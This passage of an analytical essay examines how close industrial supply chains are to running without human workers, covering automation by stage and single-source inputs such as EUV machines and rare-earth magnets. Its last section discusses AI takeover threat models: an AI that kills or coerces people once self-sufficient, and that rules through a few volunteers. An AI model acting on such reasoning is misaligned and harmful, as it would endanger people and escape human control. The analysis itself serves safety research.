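AI can take over some of that judgement too. In 2022 the Japanese firms Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a distillation column at a working chemical plant for 35 days. The column used waste heat, which made its temperature hard to keep steady, so operators had previously set the valves by hand. The plant adopted the system permanently in 2023, after about a year of use. This is good evidence that AI can replace an experienced operator at a difficult control task. However, the AI controlled only one column, and people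 still looked after its pumps and the rest of the plant.

Plants that handle hot solids need people for more tasks, including sampling molten metal, clearing blockages and replacing furnace linings. Rolling finished steel is simpler. The Austrian steelmaker Voestalpine opened a mill in 2017 that needed only 14 people on the production line to make 500,000 tonnes of steel wire a year, not counting support staff in jobs such as shipping. That is about 36,000 tonnes per production-line worker. The Australian steelworks that Handmer describes makes less than 200 tonnes per worker, but its staff do far more than roll wire. A firm can report a very low headcount by counting only the people who run its most automated machine.

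### Parts and machine tools

A computer-controlled machine tool can cut metal all night if a robot loads it. It stops when the cutting tool breaks, shavings jam it or it runs out of blanks. People set up the machine for each new part, which takes much more of the working day in a small workshop than in a factory that makes the same shaft all year.

Fanuc, the Japanese robot maker whose 1980 factory plan included 100 supervisors, has run some production with the lights off since 2001. Its machines can reportedly work unsupervised for up to 30 days, but people must first stock them with tools and materials.

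China's metal and machinery firms installed 78,700 industrial robots in 2025, 44% more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). These installations are more relevant to industrial closure than those in an industry such as food packing, because metal and machinery firms make the equipment that other factories need.

Across all manufacturing, there are only 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, or one for every 66. South Korea has the highest ratio, with about one for every nine. These figures come from *Press Releases* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. They don't measure what share of the work robots do, since one robot might replace several welders while another only stacks boxes.

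### Chip plants

A modern chip plant moves silicon wafers almost entirely without people. Small vehicles on ceiling rails carry the wafers in sealed boxes between hundreds of machines. Software routes each box, and the machines unload and process the wafers automatically. Keeping people away also protects the wafers from dust.

Wafer handling is automated, but chip companies still need a large staff. TSMC shipped the equivalent of about 12.9 million 300-millimetre wafers in 2024 and had roughly 84,000 employees, which is about 150 wafers per employee. Output per production worker was higher, because many of those employees develop new processes or work in offices.

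Much of the remaining manual work in chip factories is maintenance. Etching leaves deposits inside a machine, so technicians have to open it, clean it, replace worn parts and close it again without letting in dirt. In his debate with Cotra, Lee guessed that chip makers had already automated most routine tasks and still needed people mainly because machines break.

In December 2024, the equipment maker Lam Research introduced Dextro, a mobile robotic arm for maintenance that can clean part of an etching machine, fit replacement parts and tighten bolts more consistently than a person. A technician still guides it, so someone must be on site, and it works on only a few types of machine.

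### Assembly, and robots that build robots

Robots do nearly all of the welding in a modern car-body plant, but people still fit most of the seats, trim and wiring. Wiring is harder to automate than welding because a cable bends differently each time a robot picks it up, while a car door is stiff and arrives in the same position every time.

Makers of industrial robots also benefit from working with rigid parts, and they already use robots to build robots in regular production. Besides Fanuc, the Swiss firm ABB opened a factory in Shanghai in 2022 where robots assemble other robots, and an IFR photograph shows Yaskawa's robots doing the same. Some of these factories also machine the parts, which goes well beyond what the Cornell cubes did when they stacked themselves into copies. They still employ people and buy chips, bearings and other components. None has shown that robots could do even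 all the labour that goes into a robot, including the work at its suppliers.

Humanoid makers are much further behind. In February 2025 the American firm Apptronik and the contract manufacturer Jabil announced a trial in which humanoids would sort and carry parts in Jabil's factory. If the trial succeeded, the robots could later help build more of themselves. A month later another American firm, Figure AI, announced a factory that could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year with some help from its own robots. These were plans for trials and future production, so they are weak evidence that humanoids now do a useful share of the work of building humanoids.

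Denain and Rivière give rough staffing figures for humanoid robot factories. The American firm Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at a factory that could eventually make 10,000 humanoids a year, or 20 per worker. It currently makes perhaps 150 to 500 a year. For worldwide production of 10 million a year, Denain and Rivière estimate a factory workforce of 40,000 to 120,000, or 80 to 250 robots per worker, based on battery and car plants.

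This estimate assumes humanoid factories will become far more efficient than in Agility's plan. If they had as many workers per square metre as Agility's plant, they would need nearly 800,000 people. Neither total includes the people who make the motors, gears or chips.

### Construction

Construction is the least automated stage. Machines can level ground by satellite positioning, mark a building's layout on the floor and drive posts for solar panels. IFR's press page shows a mobile factory from the Italian firm Comau that installs solar trackers, the frames that turn panels towards the sun. These are repetitive jobs on fairly open ground. Inside a half-built factory, by contrast, the workspace changes every day, and workers have to fit pipes around whatever the previous crew left behind.

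Fast factory construction has so far relied on many well-organized workers. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, each needing 2,000 construction workers, or about 40,000 in total. They assume ordinary human managers and workers, so their building times don't depend on progress in construction robots.

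The lag in automating construction matters because an economy growing as fast as Binder's would have to build a great deal. An industry that had automated everything except construction could keep its existing plants running for years, but it couldn't build new ones.

### Electricity

Power grids make most of their second-by-second adjustments automatically. Controllers raise or lower output as demand changes, and protective switches cut off a damaged line faster than a person could react. Operators can run many hydroelectric dams, wind farms and solar farms from hundreds of kilometres away.

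Power plants vary widely in how many people they need on site. A large nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800 people, while a gas-fired plant with similar output may need only a few dozen. Solar farms have even fewer permanent staff, but someone must still replace failed inverters, the devices that convert the panels' direct current into alternating current. A photograph in S&P Global (2023) shows people cleaning solar panels by hand at an Australian site owned by the mining company BHP, a job that mining companies hoped to give to robots.

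Robots have made more progress with inspection than repair. Drones photograph power lines, and four-legged robots read gauges in substations. The Latvian firm Aerones makes robots that climb wind turbines and repair worn blade edges. They remove most of the dangerous climbing, but technicians bring the equipment to the turbine, set it up and control it. After a storm, crews still have to clear fallen trees, reach the broken lines and put them back up.

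### Freight and warehouses

The American company Aurora began driverless commercial truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer, but the software still did the driving. Motorways are easier for the software to drive than the last few kilometres to a mine or factory, and people still inspect and refuel the trucks at each end. At automated container ports, cranes and vehicles can move containers without drivers, but dockworkers usually fasten the containers to the ship by hand.

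Warehouses are more automated. Manufacturers shipped 117,000 professional transport and logistics robots in 2025, according to IFR. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, but it still had more than 1.5 million employees. Many of its robots carry shelves to people, who pick out the goods. This can save a lot of walking, but every picking station still has a person.

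### Maintenance

Machines at every stage need repair. Sensors can detect a worn bearing from its vibration, and software can order the replacement and choose a convenient time to fit it. Fitting it is harder to automate. A mechanic may have to remove a rusted guard and reach behind a pipe, and may then find that the shaft is damaged too. Two identical pumps can need different repairs after ten years of use.

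Automation also creates some of this work. American industry employs more than half a million machinery mechanics and related maintenance workers, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their numbers to grow much faster than average over the decade to 2034, partly because firms are installing more automated machinery. Soha notes that mines with driverless trucks need fewer drivers but more people to look after software, sensors and networks.

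A special-purpose robot for every repair would be hopelessly expensive, hence Cotra's bet on general-purpose ones.

### Are there enough robots to do the rest?

Factories had five million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 during the year, 59% of them in China. These additions equaled about 13% of the stock at the start of the year, so roughly 4% of that stock must have dropped out of the count. IFR has traditionally estimated the stock by assuming that a robot works for 12 years, so the 4% doesn't directly measure how fast robots wear out.

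The total exceeded the 575,000 installations that IFR had forecast for 2025 in *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). IFR now expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, about 7% a year, installations would double in ten years. Most of these robots are arms bolted to the floor, so they could not leave their workstations to repair other equipment.

Humanoids are far fewer, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026), and IDC nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews,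 *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026).

The growth rates agree more closely than the totals. Shipments were 3.7 to 5.3 times as high as in the first half of 2025, so they doubled roughly every five to six months. In an April 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimated about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and a doubling time of six months. Their trend has held so far, though they warned that it started from a tiny base and that most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

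Forecasters all expect growth in humanoid robot shipments to slow. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, a doubling every 16 months. IDC forecasts 750,000 for 2030, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)*.

Some companies have done worse than the trend. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that Tesla planned to make 5,000 of its humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. Tesla isn't on IDC's list of the ten largest shippers for the first half of 2026, though Figure AI ranked tenth with only tens of robots. The list might leave out robots that Tesla made for its own use, but Tesla's absence is hard to reconcile with a plan for 50,000. Almost all of the growth has come from China.

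Denain and Rivière also looked for parts that would run short, and found the tightest limit in *reducers*, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Existing reducer factories could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if they sold only to humanoid makers. Shipments of 50,000 to 60,000 humanoids in 2026 would use about a tenth of that capacity. Reducer makers would have to expand to meet IDC's 2030 forecast, but Denain and Rivière think they could at least quadruple their output by then.

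They also considered what would happen if humanoids suddenly became good enough for most manual work at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030, they could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. This calculation leaves out most of the effect of robots helping to build robots, which could speed up later rounds of production. It also assumes the breakthrough in ability that Cotra and Lee disagree about.

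Shipments are a poor measure of that ability. Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, but Counterpoint expects such uses to overtake entertainment, research and data collection only over the next five years. Webtekno attributes much of the Chinese demand to state-backed "robot schools", which buy humanoids to train AI for physical work. These robots might eventually help to automate factories, but they aren't doing factory jobs yet.

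Price is less of an obstacle. IDC's figures imply that the average humanoid sold for about $29,600, almost exactly what Binder assumes for a robot that can replace several workers. But humanoids still need to be proven reliable and efficient, according to IFR's list of trends for 2026 in Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026*.

### Ten stages and one pair of hands

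Suppose ten stages turn ore into 100 motors a day: digging, hauling, smelting, refining, wire drawing, machining, chip making, winding, assembly and delivery. Each stage involves work that would take people 100 hours a day. Machines do all of it, except that a person lifts each coil of wire onto a winding machine. This takes half a minute per motor, or 50 minutes a day, so the chain is 99.9% automated by labour hours.

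If that person leaves, winding stops. If the factory has 300 wound motors in stock, assembly can continue for three days before they run out. The earlier stages soon stop too, because wire piles up until the mill has no room for it, and then the refinery and smelter have no customer. If the smelter cools with metal inside, it may need major repairs before it can restart. Cotra mentions real factories like this, which are almost fully automated but still have someone picking things up and putting them down.

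Now suppose a robot takes over the lifting, so all ten stages can run without people. Each stage runs for an average of 50 days before it develops a fault that only a person can fix. If the faults occur at random, the chain will have one about every five days. If mechanics take a day to fix each fault and there is no stock between stages, the chain runs for five days out of six and averages 83 motors a day. With no mechanics, it makes about 500 motors and then stops permanently.

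Perfecting one stage would hardly help. A smelter that never failed would lengthen the chain's average run without human help from five days to about five and a half. If robots could fix 99 out of 100 faults, including faults in one another, the average run would be about 500 days.

Spare parts and duplicate machines can also keep production going for longer after a fault. A second winding machine helps if the two break at different times, but not if both need the same sensor and nobody can replace it. Faults aren't always independent, either. A power cut could stop all ten stages at once, and the repair robots would also need electricity.

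The staffing figures below cover different kinds of workers and products, so they can't be used to rank the stages. A figure from one company or site may be far from typical.

| Stage | What can run without people on site | What people still do | Staffing or extent of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Truck haulage and some ore trains | Most loading and blasting, and repairs | Perhaps 4% of surface-mining trucks are driverless; one remote supervisor per 100 trucks, according to a supplier |
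| Refining and chemicals | Much of normal operation | Start-ups, sampling, relining and serious faults | 14 line workers for 500,000 tonnes of steel wire a year at one mill |
| Parts and machine tools | Repetitive machining, for up to 30 days at Fanuc | Set-up, restocking and repairs | 152 industrial robots per 10,000 employees across all manufacturing |
| Chip fabrication | Moving and processing wafers | Maintenance, installation and solving process problems | About 150 wafers a year per TSMC employee, including research staff |
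| Assembly | Welding and much work with rigid parts | Cables, trim and awkward fittings | 20 humanoids a year per worker at Agility's target output |
| Construction | A few repetitive tasks | Nearly everything else | About 2,000 builders for each very large factory |
| Electricity | Normal generation and balancing at many sites | Repairs, storm recovery and much of nuclear operation | A few dozen workers at a large gas plant; 500–800 at a nuclear plant |
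| Logistics | Some warehouse transport, port moves and motorway driving | Most driving, picking and loading | Over 1 million robots and 1.5 million employees at Amazon |
| Maintenance | Monitoring and some inspection | Nearly all repairs | More than half a million mechanics and related workers in American industry |

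## Inputs that few producers can make

A factory that ran without people would still stop if the only firm that makes a part it needs stopped delivering. The world economy as a whole imports nothing, but every country and company in it depends on others for some materials and parts.

*Manufacturing and the US Economy* partly explains why some goods have few producers. Firms usually make cement and cars near their buyers, because these goods are expensive to ship and a factory stops gaining from extra size long before it could supply the whole world. Chips and flat screens are cheap to ship, and their makers keep gaining from size, so a few places supply everyone. Many vitamin parts probably have few producers for the same reasons.

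Suppose two countries each make 98 of the 100 inputs their industries need. If one lacks magnets and gallium and the other lacks lithography machines and photoresist, the two are closed together, although neither is alone. If both lack photoresist, they still depend on a third country for it.

### The only maker of EUV machines

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Each of its most advanced machines weighs 180 tons, and an EUV machine costs around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

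ASML itself is far from closed. It has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. One of them, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, makes all of its optical components, according to the blog longform.social. These include mirrors that have more than 100 precisely made layers and can take months to produce. ASML's machines also contain rare earths, most of which come from China, and China in turn depends on ASML. When China announced new export controls in October 2025, ASML's finance chief said the company had enough material for the "next couple of months", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*.

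Building a second source would take a long time. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercially available chips made with the technology came in 2019. Much of the difficulty was producing enough light. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the first prototype system the company released, in 2010, produced one watt of EUV light, enough for customers to experiment with but far too little for mass production.

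Expanding the existing source is quicker. Heise's *Lithography systems* reported that ASML expected revenue of €36–40 billion in 2026 and could raise production only gradually, partly because of suppliers such as Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf. By October, ASML expected €44–45 billion, up 35–38% from 2025. Revenue growth is only a rough guide to growth in the number of machines, because revenue also reflects prices and servicing. But if the supply of machines grew by 35% a year, it would double in about 2.3 years. An economy that doubled every year, as Binder's could, would have to wait for new lithography machines or use fewer of them per unit of output.

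If ASML stopped delivering, its customers could keep using the machines they had, as long as someone maintained them. The loss would first prevent expansion and only later reduce production.

### Photoresist, quartz and gallium

Chip plants use up some photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, on every wafer. A few firms, most of them Japanese, make nearly all advanced photoresist. These firms need very pure chemicals and long trials with each customer, because a slight change in the recipe can ruin chips. Photoresist also deteriorates in storage, often within a year, so a plant can't stockpile ten years' supply.

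In July 2019, Japan tightened its controls on exports to South Korea of three chip-making materials, including photoresist for EUV lithography. South Korea's chip plants kept running. Japan still approved some shipments, and Samsung reportedly got photoresist from a Belgian plant part-owned by the Japanese firm JSR. It took about two and a half years for a photoresist from the Korean firm Dongjin Semichem to pass Samsung's tests, even though Dongjin was an established chemical company and Samsung was the world's largest memory-chip maker.

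China has further to go in producing photoresist. ECNS's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (2026) reports that Jiangsu Nata developed one of the country's first photoresists for argon fluoride lithography, which is a generation older than EUV, and earned just over 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) from it in 2024. The chip industry uses photoresist on every wafer, so this is a tiny amount.

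Stocks of high-purity quartz have helped cover a short interruption in supply. Wafer manufacturers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and impurities in the quartz would contaminate the silicon. Much of the best quartz for this purpose comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where two companies mine it. Hurricane Helene stopped both in September 2024. They resumed production within weeks, and there was no general chip shortage because the companies and their customers had quartz and crucibles in store. A permanent loss would be much harder to manage. Other deposits and synthetic quartz exist, but they may cost more, and crucible makers would have to test them before using them.

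Gallium is a metal used in LEDs, radio chips and power electronics. China accounted for 99% of the world's supply in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*, which cites the US Geological Survey. Producers mostly recover gallium from the liquid that alumina refineries use to process bauxite, so a new producer needs access to a refinery as well as its own extraction plant.

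China's near-monopoly on gallium shouldn't be an insuperable obstacle, because gallium is a byproduct of refining alumina, which many countries do. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all produced new gallium until the 2010s, when low prices made it unprofitable. The near-monopoly therefore seems to reflect China's low prices more than an inability to make gallium elsewhere. Restarting production takes time, though. In November 2025, Tom's Hardware predicted that no Western project would reach a useful scale within 12 months.

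China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. In late November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Exporters still need licences, and sales to American military users remain banned. The full ban also covered antimony. While it was in force, American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped, which suggests that some Chinese antimony was arriving indirectly.

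### When the magnets stopped arriving

China has a larger share of rare-earth processing than of rare-earth production. Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* puts China's share at about 69% of output and 85% of processing capacity. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) puts it at 91% of refining and 94% of magnet production, but cites no source for either figure. A country could therefore open its own mine and still have to send the ore to China for processing.

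In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, and for magnets made with them. Exporters had to wait for approval, and in May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week that month because it lacked magnets. Suzuki suspended production of the Swift in Japan, and several European parts makers stopped production lines.

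These factories had buildings, workers, power and nearly all of their parts. They could in principle have used motors with weaker magnets or none, but a carmaker may need years to redesign and test a part. Their stocks of magnets lasted only weeks, so they still needed magnets that May.

Magnet exports recovered during the summer as China issued more licences. In October 2025, China announced much broader controls, which would have required foreign firms to get a Chinese licence even for some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. It paused these controls in November, and a year later extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The pause did not cover the April licensing rules, as Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* noted when the pause began. In late 2026,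 foreign manufacturers could get magnets again, but still needed Chinese officials to approve the exports.

Japan's experience shows how slowly alternatives can develop under ordinary commercial conditions. After China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan helped finance the Australian producer Lynas. Lynas began separating rare earths in Malaysia in 2013, but produced its first separated dysprosium only in 2025. It might have done so much sooner if buyers had been willing to pay more than the Chinese price, so the 15-year wait may be longer than engineers would need to build an alternative.

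### Costly shortages and complete stops

Losing the supply of a small input can do far more damage than a rise in its price. Suppose a $30,000 car contains $30 worth of rare-earth magnets. If the price of the magnets rises tenfold, the car costs $270 more to make, which is less than 1% of its price. If the magnets don't arrive, the carmaker can't finish the car.

The effect of a partial cut in magnet supply depends on who gets what remains. If supply falls by a fifth and buyers can bid freely, the users who value magnets least will give them up, and a carmaker could probably outbid them. Under a licensing system, a firm that offers a high price may still get nothing because its application is pending, so a moderate fall in total exports can stop some important factories while less important ones keep running.

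Large power transformers are in short supply, but no single producer controls them. Factories on several continents make them, mostly to order, from copper and a special electrical steel. Buyers in the United States have often waited two years or more. These waits can delay a new data centre or power station, but the existing grid keeps working unless transformers fail faster than utilities can replace them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that specialised equipment can take more than a year to arrive, although its main case assumes an average equipment lag of one month. Longer waits for a few items would slow growth but not stop it.

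| Input | Main producers | What would stop first without deliveries | Possible stopgaps | Evidence on building a second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | One firm in the Netherlands | Expansion of advanced chip production | Older lithography machines, at higher cost | Nearly two decades from ASML's prototype to commercial chips |
| Advanced photoresist | A few firms, mostly Japanese | Chip production, probably within months | Small stocks, or the same firms' plants elsewhere | About two and a half years for one Korean product |
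| High-purity quartz | Two firms in North Carolina for much of the best grade | Growth of silicon crystals, once stocks ran out | Stocks, other deposits or synthetic quartz | No long interruption so far |
| Gallium | Nearly all in China | Production of some LEDs and radio and power chips | Recycled scrap, or silicon for some uses | More than a year |
| Rare-earth magnets | Mostly in China | Production of some motors and cars, within weeks | Other kinds of motor, after a redesign | 15 years before Lynas separated dysprosium |

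### China's attempt to make its own chip equipment

China is trying to close one of these gaps, with more money and engineers than almost any other country could assign. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML has never sold one there. According to a Reuters report reposted on SoylentNews, Chinese officials now require chip makers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese firms. One of the report's sources said the eventual aim was 100%.

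How self-sufficient China is in chipmaking equipment depends on the measure, as with any closure fraction. Chinese machines made up 35% of the equipment installed in the country's chip plants in 2025 but only 23% of the plants' spending on new equipment, according to JW Insights research reported in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). The likely reason is that Chinese firms have mostly replaced the cheaper machines.

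The 35% figure is doubtful. The share was supposedly 25% a year earlier, and chip-making machines last for many years. Ignoring scrapped machines, the total number would have had to grow by 15% in a year even if every new machine was Chinese, and by two-thirds if half were. The figure may cover only recent installations.

The shares also differ by type of machine. CNews' *Китай резко ускорил импортозамещение «железа» для выпуска чипов* (2026) gives over 40% for machines that etch wafers or deposit thin films, 25% for measuring equipment and 18% for lithography. A chip plant needs all of these, so one with Chinese machines for everything except lithography would score well on most measures of closure but could not print a circuit without imports.

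China is making progress in lithography, but slowly. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (The Standard, July 2026) reported that a state-owned company had begun to mass-produce deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, but the machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's five machines a year with ASML's 130.

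The Chinese manufacturer SMEE says it buys more than 90% of the key components for its chip-plant lithography systems within China (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). This figure is the company's own and may cover only its direct purchases. If its suppliers in turn imported a tenth of what they needed, a 90% share would drop to 81%. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that late component deliveries could delay the industry's record orders.

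An EUV machine is much harder to make. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The prototype is poor evidence that China can make such a machine alone. Former ASML engineers built it, and Reuters' sources said the work would have been nearly impossible without their knowledge. The team took parts from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer, and used restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. It struggled most with the optics, because it couldn't get mirrors like Zeiss's. But the team knew from the start that EUV lithography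 works, something ASML had to find out.

In autumn 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed its own 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, describes it as three to five years from mass production. Its output is far above ASML's one watt in 2010, but commercial machines need hundreds of watts, sustained reliably for long periods.

### How China makes advanced chips without EUV

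China has so far been able to make advanced chips in limited numbers without access to EUV machines, by using ASML's DUV machines instead. Its chip makers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines from ASML between 2024 and early 2026, and over 300 are thought to be running in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Engineers can print finer circuits than these machines would normally allow by exposing each wafer several times. This costs more, and fewer of the chips work, but the telecoms company Huawei gets its Ascend AI chips this way.

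That substitute depends on imports too. The memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). But the article also estimates, citing no source, that Chinese plants would produce fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months of losing ASML's maintenance. If that is right, output from the firms' existing machines would fall before the stockpile ran out.

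The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could test this because it would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict both sales and servicing. A House committee approved a narrower version in April 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. The bill was still not law in November, and Congress was considering attaching it to a defence bill due for a vote in December (CNews' *Готовим меры против США* (2026)). ASML's finance chief argues that such limits might slow China but wouldn't stop it from building its own equipment. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the evidence so far is consistent with it.

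### Russian cars under sanctions

Russia lost many of its suppliers much more suddenly. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments restricted exports to it, and many foreign firms left, including most of the carmakers with factories there. Russia's passenger car production fell from about 1.36 million in 2021 to about 450,000 in 2022, the lowest in decades.

The country's largest carmaker, AvtoVAZ, stopped production for part of that spring. In June it restarted with a simplified Lada Granta that had no airbags or anti-lock brakes. The government had relaxed its safety and emissions rules to allow this. Airbags and anti-lock brakes were in short supply, but AvtoVAZ could leave them out because a car can be driven without them, which is not true of fuel injectors or wheel bearings.

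Within about a year, AvtoVAZ began restoring the missing equipment, partly with Chinese components. A former Renault factory in Moscow began assembling a Chinese model from imported kits and selling it under an old Soviet brand name, Moskvich. By 2024 national production had recovered to roughly 750,000 cars, a little over half the 2021 level. The industry was making ordinary cars again within two years, mainly by changing suppliers, and it depended on China for many of the parts it had once bought from Europe and Japan.

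Reuters found in 2023 that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines in a little over a year despite the sanctions, often through intermediaries in countries such as Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates. The fact that Russian airlines can still fly Boeing and Airbus planes is therefore weak evidence that Russia can maintain them by itself.

### How much outside help was there?

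None of these industries lost every outside input. South Korea could get photoresist from Belgium, Russia could buy car parts from China, and Chinese engineers could buy old ASML machines at auction. The cases show how well a large industrial economy copes with losing some inputs, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if it lost them all at once.

They also had millions of workers, including experienced engineers. In Shenzhen, a team of about 100 recent graduates takes lithography components apart and reassembles them while cameras film each desk. An AI-run industry might do this work faster, or it might lack the hands and unwritten knowledge to do it.

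An AI-run system that took over industry worldwide would already include ASML, Zeiss and China's magnet plants, and would need to replace only the people who work in them. A system confined to a single country would have to replace workers and also make whatever that country now imports.

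## What self-sufficient machines would change for human power and safety

As long as industry needs people to run and repair it, an AI system with the goal of continuing to exist has a reason to keep them alive. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues that a transformative AI (TAI) that killed everyone would also destroy itself, because the power grid would fail and the AI's processors, which last about five to seven years, could not be replaced. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra likewise argues that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would not survive either.

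The argument has four premises:

- The AI system needs a working industry.
- That industry needs people.
- The system knows this.
- It cares enough about its own future to act on it.

Few people would dispute that today's AI systems depend on industry, or that industry depends on people. A future system's knowledge and goals are much harder to predict.

### Would it know, and would it care?

An AI system might wrongly believe it could run everything itself. AI Impacts argues that a cautious system wouldn't risk its future on untested skills. Robot hands as good as human ones wouldn't guarantee those skills, since most people can't make a computer chip. Testing the skills would mean making chips and running a power grid, which people would notice far more easily than an AI deceiving them about its goals.

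This is less reassuring if Cotra is right that companies will automate the supply chain as fast as they can, because they would then do most of the testing themselves, for profit.

The argument also does not hold for a system that misjudges its dependence. Like the makers of Fogbank, it could depend on an input without realising it. It would eventually run down without that input, but it could kill people first.

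The system might not need to be fully self-sufficient when human support ends. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay accepted that an AI would depend on people for some time, but thought the essay exaggerated the difficulties because it didn't look for solutions as a motivated AI would. This view has some support, because if a sixth of the working processors failed each year, about 40% would still work after five years, which might be long enough to fill the remaining gaps in the production chain. But the processors would be useless if the grid failed within weeks. Cotra thinks AI systems might struggle to build robots quickly enough to maintain the grid, though she says they could find a creative solution.

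On whether an AI would care about its future, AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might have no long-term goals, but argues that an AI without such goals would also have less reason to seize power. That is reasonable, but it doesn't cover an AI with a destructive goal it could achieve quickly.

Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND describes a similar requirement without assuming that the AI values survival. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he says an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the key physical systems, human help for long enough, and the ability to keep running without people. It would need that ability because some people would survive the initial collapse. This is less demanding than Cotra's standard, since the AI would have to keep running only until no people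 were left.

### Taking over while people still do the work

An AI's dependence on people might delay human extinction without preventing a takeover. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI would have no need to hurry once people had permanently lost control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly rule the world while people did essential physical work for them, some of it under coercion. Slaveholders similarly depended on the labor of people they kept enslaved.

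Dependence gives people some bargaining power, so the number of people still needed matters. Cotra says in the debate with Lee that once an AI population needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of defectors or coerced workers becomes a serious concern. If one person in 100,000 were willing to work for such a system, it would have about 80,000 volunteers worldwide. They would fill 0.4% of the jobs if the system needed 20 million workers, but if it needed only 10,000, there would be eight volunteers for every job, although many might lack the skills or live in the wrong place.

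AI Impacts makes the related point that persuading everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries, seems much harder than persuading a small group of the AI's choosing. This is an obstacle today, but it shrinks as automation spreads.

Human workers' power over production would depend on their skill as well as their number. A thousand irreplaceable specialists could stop production by walking out, but the same number of helpers following instructions through an earpiece would have much less power, because almost anyone could take their place.

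Cotra therefore doesn't think people should wait for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place. She finds the milestone useful partly because a system attempting a takeover would probably be trying to become more self-sufficient, and people could watch for that. Forethought adds that faster industrial growth could make a takeover happen sooner, since many routes to takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure.

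### Soldiers, taxpayers and oil wells

Machines that stayed under human control could still shift power between people. Binder argues that an automated industrial base would separate military strength from population. It could make shells and drones without defence workers, and using them would take fewer and fewer soldiers. A small country with such an industry could have more firepower than a much larger one without it.

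He expects a similar change within countries. He thinks governments have been more accountable because they needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

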